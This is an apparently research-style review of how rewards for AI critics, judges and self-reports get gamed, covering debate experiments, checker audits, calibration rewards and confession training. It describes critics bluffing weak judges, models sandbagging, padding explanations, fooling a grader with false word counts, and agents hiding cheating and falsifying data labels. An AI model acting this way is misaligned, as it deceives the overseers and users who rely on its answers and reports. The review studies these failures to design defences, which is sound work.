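Kenton and colleagues compare their results with those of a similar experiment, run by another team at about the same time, in which the judge hacking got worse. That team trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model, on the harder problems in the MATH dataset. The judge was either Llama 3.1 8B, a much weaker model, or a copy of Qwen without this training. In the shorter version of the game, the critic responded once to the solution. In the longer one, the solver then replied and the critic made a final statement.

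The solver's accuracy rose in every run. With the Llama judge, debate did better than training on the judge's verdicts alone but worse than training on true answers. With the Qwen judge, all the methods did about equally well. There was only one run of each kind, so the differences between methods are weak evidence.

The critics learned to attack every solution, right or wrong, calling it incomplete and inadequate in harsh, emotional language. In the longer game with the Llama judge, the share of correct verdicts fell sharply after the first 50 training steps, mostly because the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. The same happened with the Qwen judge, but more slowly and less severely.

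The longer game also gave the critic a *last-mover advantage*. It learned to say at first that the solution appeared correct, then criticise it in its final statement, when the solver could no longer reply. Irving and colleagues had warned that the order of play might favour one side, and suggested having both debaters speak at once or holding a second debate with the order reversed.

A solver can improve while the verdicts it learns from get worse. Suppose the judge at first accepts 90% of right solutions and 50% of wrong ones. After the critic learns to attack every solution, the judge accepts only 30% of right solutions and 10% of wrong ones. If 80% of solutions are right, the share of correct verdicts drops from 82% to 42%. But the judge still accepts right solutions more often than wrong ones, so training still favours them.

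On average, the solver gains t − f by being right instead of wrong, where t and f are the shares of right and wrong solutions that the judge accepts. This gain equals twice the balanced accuracy minus one, so the solver has a reason to improve as long as balanced accuracy is above 0.5. In this example, the gain falls from 0.4 to 0.2 but stays positive, so a developer who wants only better answers might tolerate a critic like this. A user who relies on the verdicts can't, because most rejected solutions would now be right.

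### Selecting arguments instead of training on them

Training debaters is expensive, so the research group Arcadia Alignment used *best-of-N selection* as a stand-in. This method draws N outputs from a model and keeps the one the judge scores highest. Like training, it favours whatever the judge rewards, but it leaves the model unchanged.

The debater was Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its hidden reasoning turned off, and the main judge was Qwen3.6-35B, which gave a one-word verdict. The 28 questions were programming problems, ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and theorems to prove in Lean, a proof-checking language. Sonnet could solve each of them, but no more than 60% of the time. For every question, the researchers collected 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique, for about $500. They could then vary how strongly they selected solutions, critiques or replies, and measure how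 often the winning solution was right.

Without a critic, selecting for the judge's approval raised accuracy on the puzzles by about 20 percentage points but lowered it on the programs and proofs. Adding an unselected critique removed much of this harm, and selecting the most damaging of ten critiques made almost no further difference. Letting the solver reply raised accuracy on programs and puzzles but lowered it on Lean proofs, where it also made the judge more likely to side with the solver. A judge that answers in one word probably can't tell whether a Lean proof works, so a reply may just give the solver another chance to persuade it. On these proofs, letting Sonnet think longer before answering worked better than debate.

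Training a critic may still help, despite the result on selected critiques. Arcadia Alignment tested too few questions to rule out small benefits, and selection helped on some individual questions. A follow-up analysis found that extra critiques helped mainly because averaging the judge's scores over several of them reduced noise. Picking the most damaging critique added little, except on programming problems when the solver could reply.

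On one programming problem, the critic won with a faulty argument. The program used a formula for the average number of random steps needed to visit every point in a network. For a centre point with two neighbours, the formula gives 6. One critique also calculated 6, which left the judge 59% confident in the program. Another calculated 4, and the judge's confidence dropped to zero.

Arcadia Alignment counts the latter as a successful counterexample, but the correct value is 5. The first step always reaches a new neighbour, and reaching the other one then takes an average of two round trips of two steps each. The program was wrong, but so was the critic's calculation. A discrimination reward would still have given this critique the maximum score.

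### Why the experiments disagree

The experiments differ in several ways at once.

| Experiment | Task | Judge | Critic | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenton and colleagues, standard judge | Maths the solver hadn't mastered | Reasons before its verdict | Trained, up to 150 words | Accuracy lasts, verdicts stay reliable for longer |
| Kenton and colleagues, weakened judge | The same | No reasoning, fewer than 50 words | Trained, bluffs often | Better than no critic, but less reliable verdicts |
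| The Qwen experiment | Maths the solver had largely mastered | Llama 3.1 8B or untrained Qwen | Trained, up to 768 tokens per turn, has the last word | Better answers, more right solutions rejected |
| Arcadia Alignment | Programs, puzzles, Lean proofs | One-word verdict | Untrained, sometimes selected | A critic usually helps, selecting critiques adds little |
| Arnesen and colleagues | Stories hidden from the judge | Trained on human verdicts | Two debaters with assigned sides, who write at the same time | Verdicts improve by 4 points |

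Judge strength is the best-supported explanation, because two teams varied it while keeping the task the same. In both experiments, critics misled the weaker judge more easily. The critics that tried to bluff Kenton and colleagues' weakened judge behaved much like those in the Qwen experiment, so the two sets of findings conflict less than they appear to.

Task difficulty probably matters too, though nobody has varied it alone. If 95% of solutions are right, a critic that only reports real errors can win at most 5% of its debates, and it can win the rest only by attacking right solutions. If a quarter are wrong, as they were near the peak in Kenton and colleagues' debates, an honest critic can win up to a quarter. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the Qwen team had to limit how long the solver could think because it could already solve most of the problems.

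In Kenton and colleagues' runs, the critic dominated the game when there were no limits on it. The critics in the Qwen experiment had several times as much space for their harsh language as Kenton and colleagues' critics did. Having the last word can't be the whole explanation, because the critic also spoke last in Kenton and colleagues' main experiment, where the judge performed well.

Results still conflict on whether the critic needs training at all. Arcadia Alignment got most of the benefit from an untrained critic, but in Kenton and colleagues' preliminary runs a frozen critic did no better than having none. Best-of-N selection may not reveal why, because it treats each question separately, whereas a solver in training can find a trick that works on every question and keep using it. Kenton and colleagues found that rewards from the judge carried over to new problems more fully than rewards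 for correct answers did. They suggest this is because the judge's weaknesses are much the same from one problem to the next, while the maths differs. A frozen critic may have similarly consistent weaknesses, which a solver has time to learn during training.

### How far this applies to a discrimination reward

Debate experiments are good evidence that training can find whatever sways a judge. A discrimination reward has the same risk, but only on wrong answers, where it is identical to the critic's reward.

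Attacking every solution would therefore usually be a poor strategy under a discrimination reward. If 80% of answers are right and the judge rejects them all, a reward for raw accuracy is only 0.2. The harsh critics in the Qwen experiment would have had to become selective, but they might have done so without giving better reasons, for example by using their harshest language only on solutions they predicted were wrong. The win-or-lose experiments can't show whether this would happen, because they never rewarded critics for helping the judge accept a right answer. Kenton and colleagues did reward a critic for correct verdicts, and its slow progress suggests that the task is hard to learn, but doesn't show which strategies it would produce.

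These experiments also provide little evidence about blanket hedging and sandbagging. A solver in a debate loses votes when it casts doubt on its own answer, so the absence of hedging shows only that the persuasion reward discourages it. Solvers stopped giving wrong answers on purpose because wrong answers tended to lose. A discrimination reward doesn't create that pressure unless it includes a bonus for being right.

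Both kinds of reward depend only on the verdict, so a model is free to choose how to obtain it. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) analyses this freedom in a protocol where a debater reports a long series of probabilities and the judge tolerates small errors in each. The debater can shift its reports slightly in one direction without affecting its chance of winning. Each report then reveals a little about some other matter that the debater wants to convey, and the total amount revealed can grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

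Holland and colleagues propose checking for a consistent bias across several rounds, which limits this tactic. Strategic flagging is harder to catch this way. If a solution contains three errors, any one of which is enough to get it rejected, a model can mention only the most harmless one and still pass every check on the accuracy of what it said.

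## Experiments that produce blanket hedging, false alarms and padding

In a debate, a failure could come from the reward, the judge or the opponent, and it is often hard to tell which. Several recent experiments use simpler tasks and replace the judge with an exact or nearly exact check. None uses a full discrimination reward, but each shows how one kind of gaming develops, and two offer ways to predict it before training starts.

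### A safe verdict that always pays

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, asked small models whether short Python functions were correct. A model that answered "buggy" also had to give an input on which the function failed, and a program tested that input. A model that answered "correct" didn't have to prove it, because tests can't rule out a bug. The reward was r for a counterexample that worked, zero for one that failed, and b for answering "correct", even if the function had a bug.

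On a buggy function, saying "correct" therefore earns b for certain. Trying to find the bug earns r with probability p, the share of the model's counterexamples that work. Trying therefore earns pr on average, which is more than b when pr/b > 1. A 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Coder started with p = 0.735, and b was 0.3. With r set to 0.388, an attempt earned 0.285 on average, slightly less than saying "correct" (a ratio of 0.95). With r set to 0.51, it earned 0.375 (a ratio of 1.25).

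Even a 5% difference in reward matters because training samples eight responses to the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If a group contains both kinds of response, the kind with the slightly higher reward tends to become more common, and this repeats at every step. At a ratio of 0.95, the Qwen model had stopped calling any function buggy within 20 steps, and it never did so again.

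The same rule predicts when a model will say "I don't know" to everything, the most extreme form of blanket hedging. On grade-school maths, Bottman and Oblomkov gave another small model a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a penalty for a wrong answer. The model was right on 70% of the problems it answered, so the highest safe penalty under the rule is 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3. With a penalty of about 9, the model ended up answering at most 3% of the problems. With a penalty of about 3, it kept answering.

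The maths model probably kept attempting problems at a penalty above 2.3 because training improved its maths before it learned to give up. Bottman and Oblomkov tested this idea on logic puzzles that asked whether a statement followed from given facts and rules. The model could answer yes without a proof, but to answer no it had to list everything that did follow. At a ratio of 0.95, all four runs with a real checker dipped and then recovered. In four control runs, the reward for an attempt was random and its average stayed at the starting level, so the model gained nothing by improving. All four ended up giving the answer that needed no proof.

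Unlike this reward, a discrimination reward uses labels, so it gives no reward when a rater accepts a buggy function. But if the model chooses its own answers, sandbagging is equally safe. These results suggest that training could push a model to sandbag even if the bonus for right answers is only slightly too small.

### False alarms when flagging pays too well

Comparing pr with b leaves out the correct functions. Training on those also makes the model more likely to say "correct", and early in training this carries over to buggy functions, because an update on one function shifts the verdict on nearly all of them. Bottman and Oblomkov therefore revise the condition to p̃r/b > 1 + κ, where p̃ is the success rate, weighted towards functions on which the model still gives both verdicts, and κ is the pull from the correct functions relative to that from the buggy ones.

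For the two code models, the corrected condition requires the ratio pr/b to be above about 2.1 at the start of training. The pull toward "correct" fades as the model settles on that verdict for correct functions, because training can't favor one verdict over another when all the verdicts in a group are the same. A run with a ratio between 1 and 2.1 should therefore get worse before it gets better. At 1.25, the Qwen model flagged 66% of buggy functions at the start, none by step 30, and 39% by step 100.

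The influence also runs the other way. If finding bugs pays very well, the habit of saying "buggy" spreads to correct functions. These are the Qwen model's results after 100 steps, with balanced accuracy calculated from the other two columns:

| Ratio pr/b | Buggy functions called buggy | Correct functions called correct | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 66% | 80% | 0.73 |
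| 0.95 | 0% | 100% | 0.50 |
| 1.25 | 39% | 97% | 0.68 |
| 2.00 | 74% | 79% | 0.77 |
| 3.00 | 93% | 45% | 0.69 |

At a ratio of 3, the other code model, Phi-3.5-mini, labeled 52% of correct functions correct, down from 74% before training. Neither model was ever rewarded for these false alarms, because no counterexample works on a correct function. They were a side effect of the reward for finding real bugs. In a further run, Bottman and Oblomkov trained the Qwen model only on buggy functions, and within 30 steps it labeled every function buggy.

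A discrimination reward also gives no reward for a false alarm that makes the rater reject a right answer, so it isn't automatically safe from this problem. A developer mainly worried about missed errors might raise the reward for exposing them, and the model could then start to cast doubt on right answers. The damage would be easy to miss in a test that counted only the errors the rater caught.

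Bottman and Oblomkov propose starting with a large reward and reducing it later, once the model has become better at finding proofs and the other items have less influence. On harder logic puzzles, they first rewarded only valid proofs, which raised p from 0.66 to 0.77. They then switched to a lower reward that would have given the original model a ratio of 0.92 but gave the improved one 1.07. In three runs, the share of honest verdicts never fell below 67% and ended at 78% to 82%. In models trained on the lower reward from the beginning, that share fell to between 4% and 15% and ended at 20% to 47%.

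Collapsed models kept the ability to tell the two kinds of puzzle apart. A simple classifier, fitted to the model's internal activations before training, still separated them with an AUC of at least 0.92 in all ten collapsed models tested. However, these models had at most 3.8 billion parameters, and the code experiments had only one run per setting. The threshold may also be harder to apply when a rater replaces the checker, because p would then depend on the rater's mistakes as well as the model's skill.

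### Padding an explanation with irrelevant reasons

A model can also game a reward by giving too many reasons. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to explain the decisions of access policies. Each policy allows or blocks an action based on ten features, such as the tool, the user's role and any earlier violations. There are only 124,416 combinations of feature values, so a program can check them all and find the smallest sets of features that determine each decision.

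This measures exactly how faithful an explanation is to the policy. *Precision* is the share of the cited features that matter, and *recall* is the share of the necessary features that the explanation cites. The true score is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), minus penalties for excessive length or a wrong decision. If three features settle a decision and the explanation cites those three plus five irrelevant ones, recall is 1 but precision is 3/8, so the score is about 0.55 before any penalties.

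Arunkumar and colleagues then trained the model with checkers that were flawed in different ways. One, the *sufficiency* checker, tested only whether the cited features were enough to settle the decision. Irrelevant features never lower this score, so citing everything is a safe strategy. After 150 steps, the measured score was 0.940, but the true score had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. One explanation from late in training cited eight features when three mattered. The explanations had also become shorter, from an average of 65 words to 57, so a length limit wouldn't have stopped the padding.

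This reward scores the reasons directly, without a rater. It resembles a discrimination reward whose rater reads the whole explanation, accepts the answer if the decisive reasons appear anywhere in it, and ignores the rest. Padding would not lower the model's reward with that rater. But if a model learned to write explanations for a model rater that reads everything, people in a hurry could find them much harder to check.

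The average score can also hide padding. When Arunkumar and colleagues tested the padded model on real policies it hadn't seen, its combined score of 0.779 was the highest of all the models they compared. It cited nearly every feature, which happened to score well on those policies, although its precision was tied for the lowest.

Padding also appears in longer and more ordinary answers. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer medical and science questions, with another model checking each answer against a list of criteria. About 90% of the weight in these lists went to things an answer should contain, and about 9% to errors or other faults it should avoid.

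In the experiment on medical questions with a strong checker, judges who used the criteria preferred the trained model's answer for 85.8% of prompts, but when the same judges compared overall quality without the criteria, they preferred the original model's answer for 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. The trained model's answers were longer and made more claims, including more false ones.

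A weak checker made this worse. During training with GPT-4o-mini as the checker, the share of newly credited criteria that three stronger judges all rejected rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions. With a stronger checker, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. Mahmoud and colleagues didn't reward correct verdicts, but a discrimination reward could have a similar effect on right answers if the rater ticks off expected topics instead of checking claims.

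### Testing the checker before training

Arunkumar and colleagues also tried to predict which checkers a model would exploit. Their audit needs no trained model:

1. Researchers write explanations of known quality for 60 cases. Some are faithful, while others leave out reasons, add irrelevant ones or give the wrong decision.
2. The checker scores them all.
3. The *selection error* is the share of pairs in which the checker gives the worse explanation the higher score, with a tie counting as half an error.

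The table compares this figure with the true score after training. The score was 0.731 at the start. Paired scores come from separate runs.

| What the checker rewards | Selection error | True score after training |
|---|---|---|
| The exact score | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| The exact score, but without telling some similar features apart | 0.030 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Recall only | 0.132 | 0.692 |
| The exact score, but misreading each feature 15% of the time | 0.143 | 0.678, 0.648 |
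| Sufficiency | 0.208 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| The correct decision only | 0.504 | 0.714 |

The last checker had by far the worst selection error, but it did less damage than most. The model nearly always gave the correct decision, so all its explanations earned the same reward, and it learned nothing from 137 of the 150 training steps. A discrimination reward could stop improving explanations in the same way once the rater's verdicts are nearly always correct, even if the explanations are still poor.

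To allow for this, Arunkumar and colleagues multiply the selection error by the share of steps that give the model something to learn from. They estimate that the true score is lower than with exact training by 1.81 times this product if the checker is too generous on average, and by 0.77 times if it is too harsh. A checker with a selection error of 0.2 that gives a useful signal on half the steps would lower the true score by about 0.18 if generous and 0.08 if harsh. A generous checker does more harm because it rewards a bad habit that the model can learn, while a harsh one mostly wastes good explanations.

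In at least one case, the audit was a better predictor than its designers' expectations. They expected the model to exploit a checker that used a Claude Haiku model to identify the cited features, because the checker's scores were too high at first. But the checker had a low selection error of 0.09 in the audit, and training with it ended at 0.865, level with exact training.

The formula is best used to rank checkers, because it is much less reliable at predicting how much damage they will do. The sufficiency checker lowered the true score in all ten repeat runs on different software and models, but by only 0.02 to 0.10, compared with about 0.22 originally. None of the possible causes that Arunkumar and colleagues tested accounted for the difference.

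More fundamentally, the audit can find only the flaws its test explanations contain. The researchers included padded explanations because they suspected padding would be a problem. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) show in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* how a small flaw can matter more than expected. They trained models on sums with decimals, using a checker that also accepted any response containing a certain word.

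When the word was "Certainly", the models learned to open with it and still did most of the arithmetic correctly, though their accuracy levelled off too early. When it was "python", they wrote code with made-up output, and accuracy fell almost to zero. Training could collapse even if the checker wrongly accepted very few answers at the start, so its initial error rate didn't predict the outcome. Wrongly rejecting right answers mostly just slowed training, which fits Arunkumar and colleagues' finding that checkers that accept wrong answers are more dangerous than ones that reject right answers.

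A developer could adapt the audit to a discrimination reward by writing several explanations for the same answer and recording the rater's verdict on each. The set should include blanket hedges, bare flags and invented faults as well as sound explanations. If an explanation citing a real fault and one citing an invented fault both led the rater to reject a wrong answer, they would tie, which counts as half an error. This would reveal one of the reward's main weaknesses before training, although it couldn't test for tricks that nobody had thought of.

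### Critics that find more bugs and invent more

A critic can pad too, by listing so many possible faults that one of them is likely to be real. OpenAI ran into this problem with CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 generation that looked for bugs in code written by ChatGPT. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes how contractors planted subtle bugs in the code and then rated several critiques of it. CriticGPT learned from a reward model that predicted their overall ratings, which were meant to favour accurate, thorough and concise critiques.

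CriticGPT caught more of the planted bugs than the contractors did, even though the contractors had a median of about 50 minutes for each piece of code. But critiques that made more claims were more likely both to catch a real bug and to include a nitpick or an invented bug. Models that invented bugs more often also caught more real ones.

McAleese and colleagues built a search method to control this balance. It generated 28 partial or complete critiques, scored each by adding the reward model's score to a bonus for every passage the critique commented on, and picked the highest. A larger bonus gave more thorough critiques with more false claims. They didn't know which setting would be best for training other models, and they said the rate of invented bugs and nitpicks was still quite high. Contractors who worked with CriticGPT did better than the model alone at any setting, because they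 deleted many of its bad suggestions. OpenAI's summary, *Finding GPT-4's mistakes with GPT-4*, also says CriticGPT's suggestions weren't always correct.

CriticGPT's reward was a person's opinion of the critique, so it could discourage false claims that the person noticed. Training without the search made the critic more cautious than ChatGPT. It made fewer false claims, but its critiques were sometimes less thorough. By contrast, a reward for helping raters tell right answers from wrong ones wouldn't discourage the critic from inventing bugs in code that was already broken.

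*DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) trained a checker to predict the scores that experts gave to mathematical proofs. On a flawed proof, the checker could get the full reward for predicting the right score even if the faults it described didn't exist. *DeepSeekMath-V2* therefore added a second model to test whether each reported fault was real and whether the faults justified the score. Including this model's feedback in the reward made the checker's reports more accurate.

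*AdvancedMathBench* (2026) instead compares the reported errors with an expert's notes on the same proof. If the checker's overall verdict is correct, it earns 1 for an exact match with the notes, 0.75 for a basic match and 0.5 for a poor one. It earns nothing if the verdict is wrong. However, experts have to mark the actual errors in every training proof, which costs far more than labelling each proof right or wrong.

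An alternative that takes fewer resources is to test whether the critique helps someone correct the answer. *Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout* (2026) describes how critiques that contain mistaken steps but reach the right final judgement add noise to the reward. The researchers had a model revise the answer several times using each critique, estimated the critique's quality from these revisions, and added that estimate to the reward for a correct judgement. This improved both the critiques and the model's own answers.

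Rewarding successful revisions favours more informative critiques than rewarding verdicts does. The word "wrong" is enough to make a rater reject the coat answer, but it doesn't show that the second 20% applies to $60. This reward can still be gamed, because a capable reviser might ignore a bad critique and solve the problem from scratch.

Rewarding revisions alone doesn't seem to be enough, however. *Critique-RL* (2025) first trained a critic to judge whether answers were right, then added a reward for helpful feedback. Removing the reward for correct judgements from the second stage, along with a term that kept the critic close to its earlier version, made its judgements significantly worse. *Learning the Loop, Not Just the Page* (2026) similarly found that critics of generated websites did better when rewards for correct judgements and helpfulness were combined in stages than when only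 one was used or both were mixed from the start.

Two other projects report good results with related rewards, though neither rules out false alarms. *RefCritic* (2025) combined two rewards and produced critics that were good at locating the first error in a solution, even without labels for individual steps. One critic's output grew from about 500 tokens to 3,500 during training, which may reflect more careful checking but would make it slow for people to read. *ExecuCritic* (2026) tied a critic's reward to whether code passed its tests, and reported no reward hacking. It suggests that the tests prevented hacking, but it didn't try starting from a critic already inclined to mislead.

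### Rewarding doubt that separates right from wrong

Scoring the model's stated confidence could also discourage blanket hedging. A model is *calibrated* if, for example, it is right on 70% of the answers to which it gives 70% confidence. But a model can be calibrated while giving every answer the same confidence, as Band and colleagues recognised.

Damani and colleagues achieved more with a reward that combined correctness with a Brier penalty. In maths, the AUC of the model's stated confidence was 0.67, compared with 0.47 after training on correctness alone. Accuracy was almost the same, at 72.7% with the combined reward and 72.9% with correctness alone. The average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 0.26 to 0.10.

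On the questions that draw on several paragraphs, telling a model trained on correctness alone to analyse its uncertainty first did little, reducing its average gap only from 0.37 to 0.34. With the new reward, the gap was 0.03. In maths, first showing the model 500 examples of such analysis raised the AUC further, to 0.78, but lowered its accuracy on other subjects from 50.9% to 43.8%. Even with the new reward, models sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that contradicted each other.

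Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, argue that calibration is the wrong target for deciding which answers to trust. In *selective prediction*, a system gives only its most confident answers and passes the rest to a person. This works well if right answers get higher confidence figures than wrong ones, even when the figures themselves are too high or too low.

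Their reward therefore depends on rank. They collect up to 1,536 answers and sort them by stated confidence. Right answers earn points and wrong answers lose them, with more points for answers ranked as more confident. In a batch of five, the points earned or lost are about 0.20, 0.45, 0.78, 1.28 and 2.28, from least to most confident. As with AUC, blanket hedging doesn't raise the reward because it doesn't change the ranking. Deliberate errors don't raise it either, because a wrong answer always loses points.

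To compare methods fairly, Luo and colleagues looked at questions that all three of their trained models got right or all three got wrong:

| Training reward | Average confidence when right | Average confidence when wrong | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Correctness and Brier penalty | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.06 |
| Ranking by confidence | 0.89 | 0.52 | 0.37 |

The second model is close to blanket hedging, although it was the best calibrated of the three. Its results look worse than those Damani and colleagues reported, perhaps partly because the two teams tested on different questions. The ranking reward also has a drawback, since 52% confidence in answers that are all wrong would mislead anyone who took the number literally. Among the 10% of answers each model was most confident in, accuracy was 66.0% with the ranking reward, 53.5% with the Brier penalty and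 45.5% with correctness alone.

These rewards are close to a discrimination reward with a rater who repeats the model's stated confidence. Experiments with them are good evidence that training can make a model's doubts more selective, which would make flagging those doubts more useful to a rater. But the rewards don't encourage a model to explain its doubts, and a reader who sees only a confidence figure has nothing to check.

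The gains can also be small in practice. Luo and colleagues tested their models on medical exam questions, a subject the models hadn't been trained on, and tried to select a set of answers that would be at least 75% right. The model with the ranking reward reached 78.9%, but it answered only 3% of the 1,273 test questions, or about 38. The model with the Brier penalty answered about 18 and got 72.2% right. With so few answers, the difference between the two could easily be chance. Both models would leave at least 97% of the questions to a doctor.

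## Whether models hide ability or withhold errors they know of

A rater can use a confidence figure to judge roughly how doubtful an answer is, but not to find what is wrong with it. When an explanation doesn't mention an error, the model may have missed the error, been unable to describe it, or known of it and left it out. Only the last counts as strategic flagging. Likewise, a model is sandbagging only if it could have done better. Researchers look for both by comparing what a model reveals under different conditions.

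### Detecting a flaw without mentioning it

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained models to answer questions, judge whether an answer had flaws, and write critiques. On their main task, summarising one aspect of a text, people found about 50% more flaws with the help of these critiques.

They then drew two answers to each question from the same model and chose between them in two ways. In the first, the model scored how likely each answer was to contain a flaw, and they chose the answer with the lower score. In the second, the model wrote a critique of each answer, people judged how serious the described flaw was, and they chose the answer with the milder flaw. If the scores pick better answers than the critiques do, the model has detected something that it left out of its critiques.

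The scores did better than the critiques on summaries and a logic task, but worse on addition and reading comprehension. On summaries, the gap was about the same for small and large models. A gap doesn't show that a model withheld anything, because, as Saunders and colleagues point out, a model might recognise the style of a writer who often makes mistakes without finding a particular mistake. These models are also several generations old, and they learned only by imitating people, so hiding a flaw couldn't have earned them a reward.

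A model in this position could still flag honestly, for example by saying that it isn't sure about the $50 coat even though it can't point to the second 20%.

Newer models can often identify a false statement when asked to check it, but they point it out less reliably when the user wants something else. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) tested seven models on false statements in five languages. Some prompts asked whether the statement was true, and others came from a student or professor who wanted reading on the subject. The models objected in 65.3% of responses to the reading requests, mostly indirectly. In 29.4% of responses, they mixed objections with praise or agreement. A study with 300 people found that such ambiguous objections may fail to correct a false belief. The false statements came from the user, however, and a model may treat its own errors differently.

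Asking a model what it knows isn't a reliable check either. In an example from *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026), a model correctly named lignite as the brown, fibrous type of coal, but said it didn't know when the researchers first asked whether it knew the answer. In another, it admitted it didn't know when they asked the question directly, then made up a detailed answer when they asked whether it knew. A tester could easily mistake this inconsistency for concealment. Internal activations can be more informative, as they were for Bottman and Oblomkov's collapsed models.

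The clearest cases of withheld faults come from agents, models that carry out long tasks with software tools. Forkast, a trade publication, reports that the UK AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that it often omitted or played down its cheating in summaries for users, while its hidden reasoning called the behaviour cheating. In 76% of the cases where it actively continued sabotage, it reasoned about the sabotage without disclosing it. The evaluation organisation METR (2026) also found that this model cheated on tests and concealed misbehaviour. *"Not solved": OpenAI discloses six new model incidents* (Constantin, 2026) reports that during training the model had added instructions to hide mistakes and invent missing data without saying so.

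OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulated research task in which Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. When Apollo Research, which ran the test, asked follow-up questions, Astra sometimes repeated the false claims or withheld corrections. Apollo doesn't consider the low rate strong evidence of good behaviour, because Astra often mentioned in its reasoning that it might be in a test.

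A model rewarded for appearing to finish a task loses reward if it admits that it cheated. These agents therefore had an incentive to hide cheating, which a discrimination reward would remove.

### Rewarding admissions separately

OpenAI has tried to remove the same motive by rewarding admissions separately. *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking that writes a second output, the *confession*, after its answer. In the confession, the model lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and that score never affects the reward for the answer.

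Suppose a model cheats on a programming task and earns 1 if the grader accepts the program, while an honest admission earns 0.5. If the admission also gets the program rejected, the model earns 0.5 by confessing and 1 by staying silent. With separate rewards, the model still earns 1 for the program and another 0.5 for the admission, so it gains by confessing. It has no reason to make a mistake so that it can confess it, because the reward for the confession doesn't reinforce the answer. A discrimination reward lacks this protection if the model chooses its own answer, because the same reward then reinforces both making an obvious mistake and admitting it.

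Rewarding the confession separately also discourages strategic flagging in a way that a discrimination reward can't. The confession's grader checks whether the report covers all the instructions and uncertainties, so leaving out a fault should lower the score. Under a discrimination reward, admitting more faults earns nothing once the rater has decided to reject the answer.

In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. That figure is a share of all cases, including those where the model followed its instructions. If it broke them in 20% of cases, for example, it would have left 22% of the violations unconfessed. OpenAI reports that nearly all the misses came from ambiguous instructions or from mistakes the model hadn't noticed. This is reassuring about the model's honesty, but it also means confessions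 offer little help with a slip like the one in the coat problem, where the model may believe its answer.

Confessions also remained reliable when the model learned to game the reward for its answers. OpenAI had the model write texts with a set number of words in each sentence, and used a weaker model that was bad at counting to judge both the texts and the confessions. The model learned to fool the judge by printing false word counts after its sentences. Over the same training, it became more likely to admit that it had missed the targets, eventually in nearly 100% of cases.

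*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains this with an example. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a problem honestly and a 50% chance of fooling the grader, it gets more reward by cheating. But admitting to the cheating is easy, and so is checking the admission. Even if a false confession also fooled its grader half the time, the model would get more reward by confessing honestly, as long as the grader accepted true confessions more than half the time. The same reasoning favours a discrimination reward, since a rater can check one fault the model points out more easily than search a whole answer for faults.

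Barak and colleagues also compared confessions before and after a newer round of training. When the model had misbehaved, training made it more likely to say plainly that it had failed an instruction rather than that it was unsure. The exception was a test in which the model learns that it won't be deployed if it scores above 50%, where its confessions appeared to get worse after training. Most of the apparent failures were borderline cases in which the model admitted that it had submitted wrong answers but not that it had done so to stay below the threshold. These partial confessions would give a rater enough information to reject the answers, so a discrimination reward would score them the same as complete ones.

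It isn't clear how much of the improvement comes from greater honesty. If nearly all the misses come from confusion, the training may mostly have made the model more thorough. Confessions also aren't always the best information for a monitor. When Barak and colleagues had another model try to detect influences such as a hint in the question, it often did worse with the confession than with the hidden reasoning.

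Training a model to admit factual errors can also make it admit to hidden objectives. Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations. In half of them, the model gave a wrong answer to a factual question and admitted it when asked. They then gave the model longer tasks, with instructions that included a secret objective and an order not to reveal it. The original model always denied having such an objective (an F1 score of 0), while the trained model's admissions scored 0.98. However, the trained model pursued the secret objectives as successfully as the original. The test was also easier than finding a mistake in its own reasoning, because the model only had to reveal an instruction it could still read.

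Chaurasia, Tan and Li found that this method also led the model to make more mistakes on questions similar to the training questions. The model was probably imitating the training conversations, which contained wrong answers as well as admissions. A tester who saw only the fall in accuracy might mistake it for sandbagging.

OpenAI's method avoids training on planted errors, but the same weights produce the answer and the confession, so training one could affect the other. *Split Personality Training* (2026) trains an adapter, a small set of extra weights, to report honestly. The adapter stays off while the model writes its answer, so training it can't change the answer.

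Developers could also undo the separation by using confessions to penalise the behaviour they reveal. *Fixed or just hidden?* (2026) models an agent that can work honestly, cheat openly, cheat in secret or report that a task can't be solved. If cheating loses its reward only when detected, training can favour concealment. Combining penalties with a reward for honest reports can help, but the result depends on the size of that reward and the share of reports that someone checks. If the reward is large and few reports are checked, the model could gain by declaring a solvable task impossible, which is a form of sandbagging. For example, honest work might earn 0.6 after subtracting the effort involved, while an unchecked report earns 0.7.

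### Underperforming on purpose

Models can underperform when told to. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes an early experiment in which researchers instructed a model to answer wrongly if the correct answer might provide dangerous information. The model did so, though it readily answered correctly under other instructions. This shows that it could sandbag, but the motive came entirely from the researchers.

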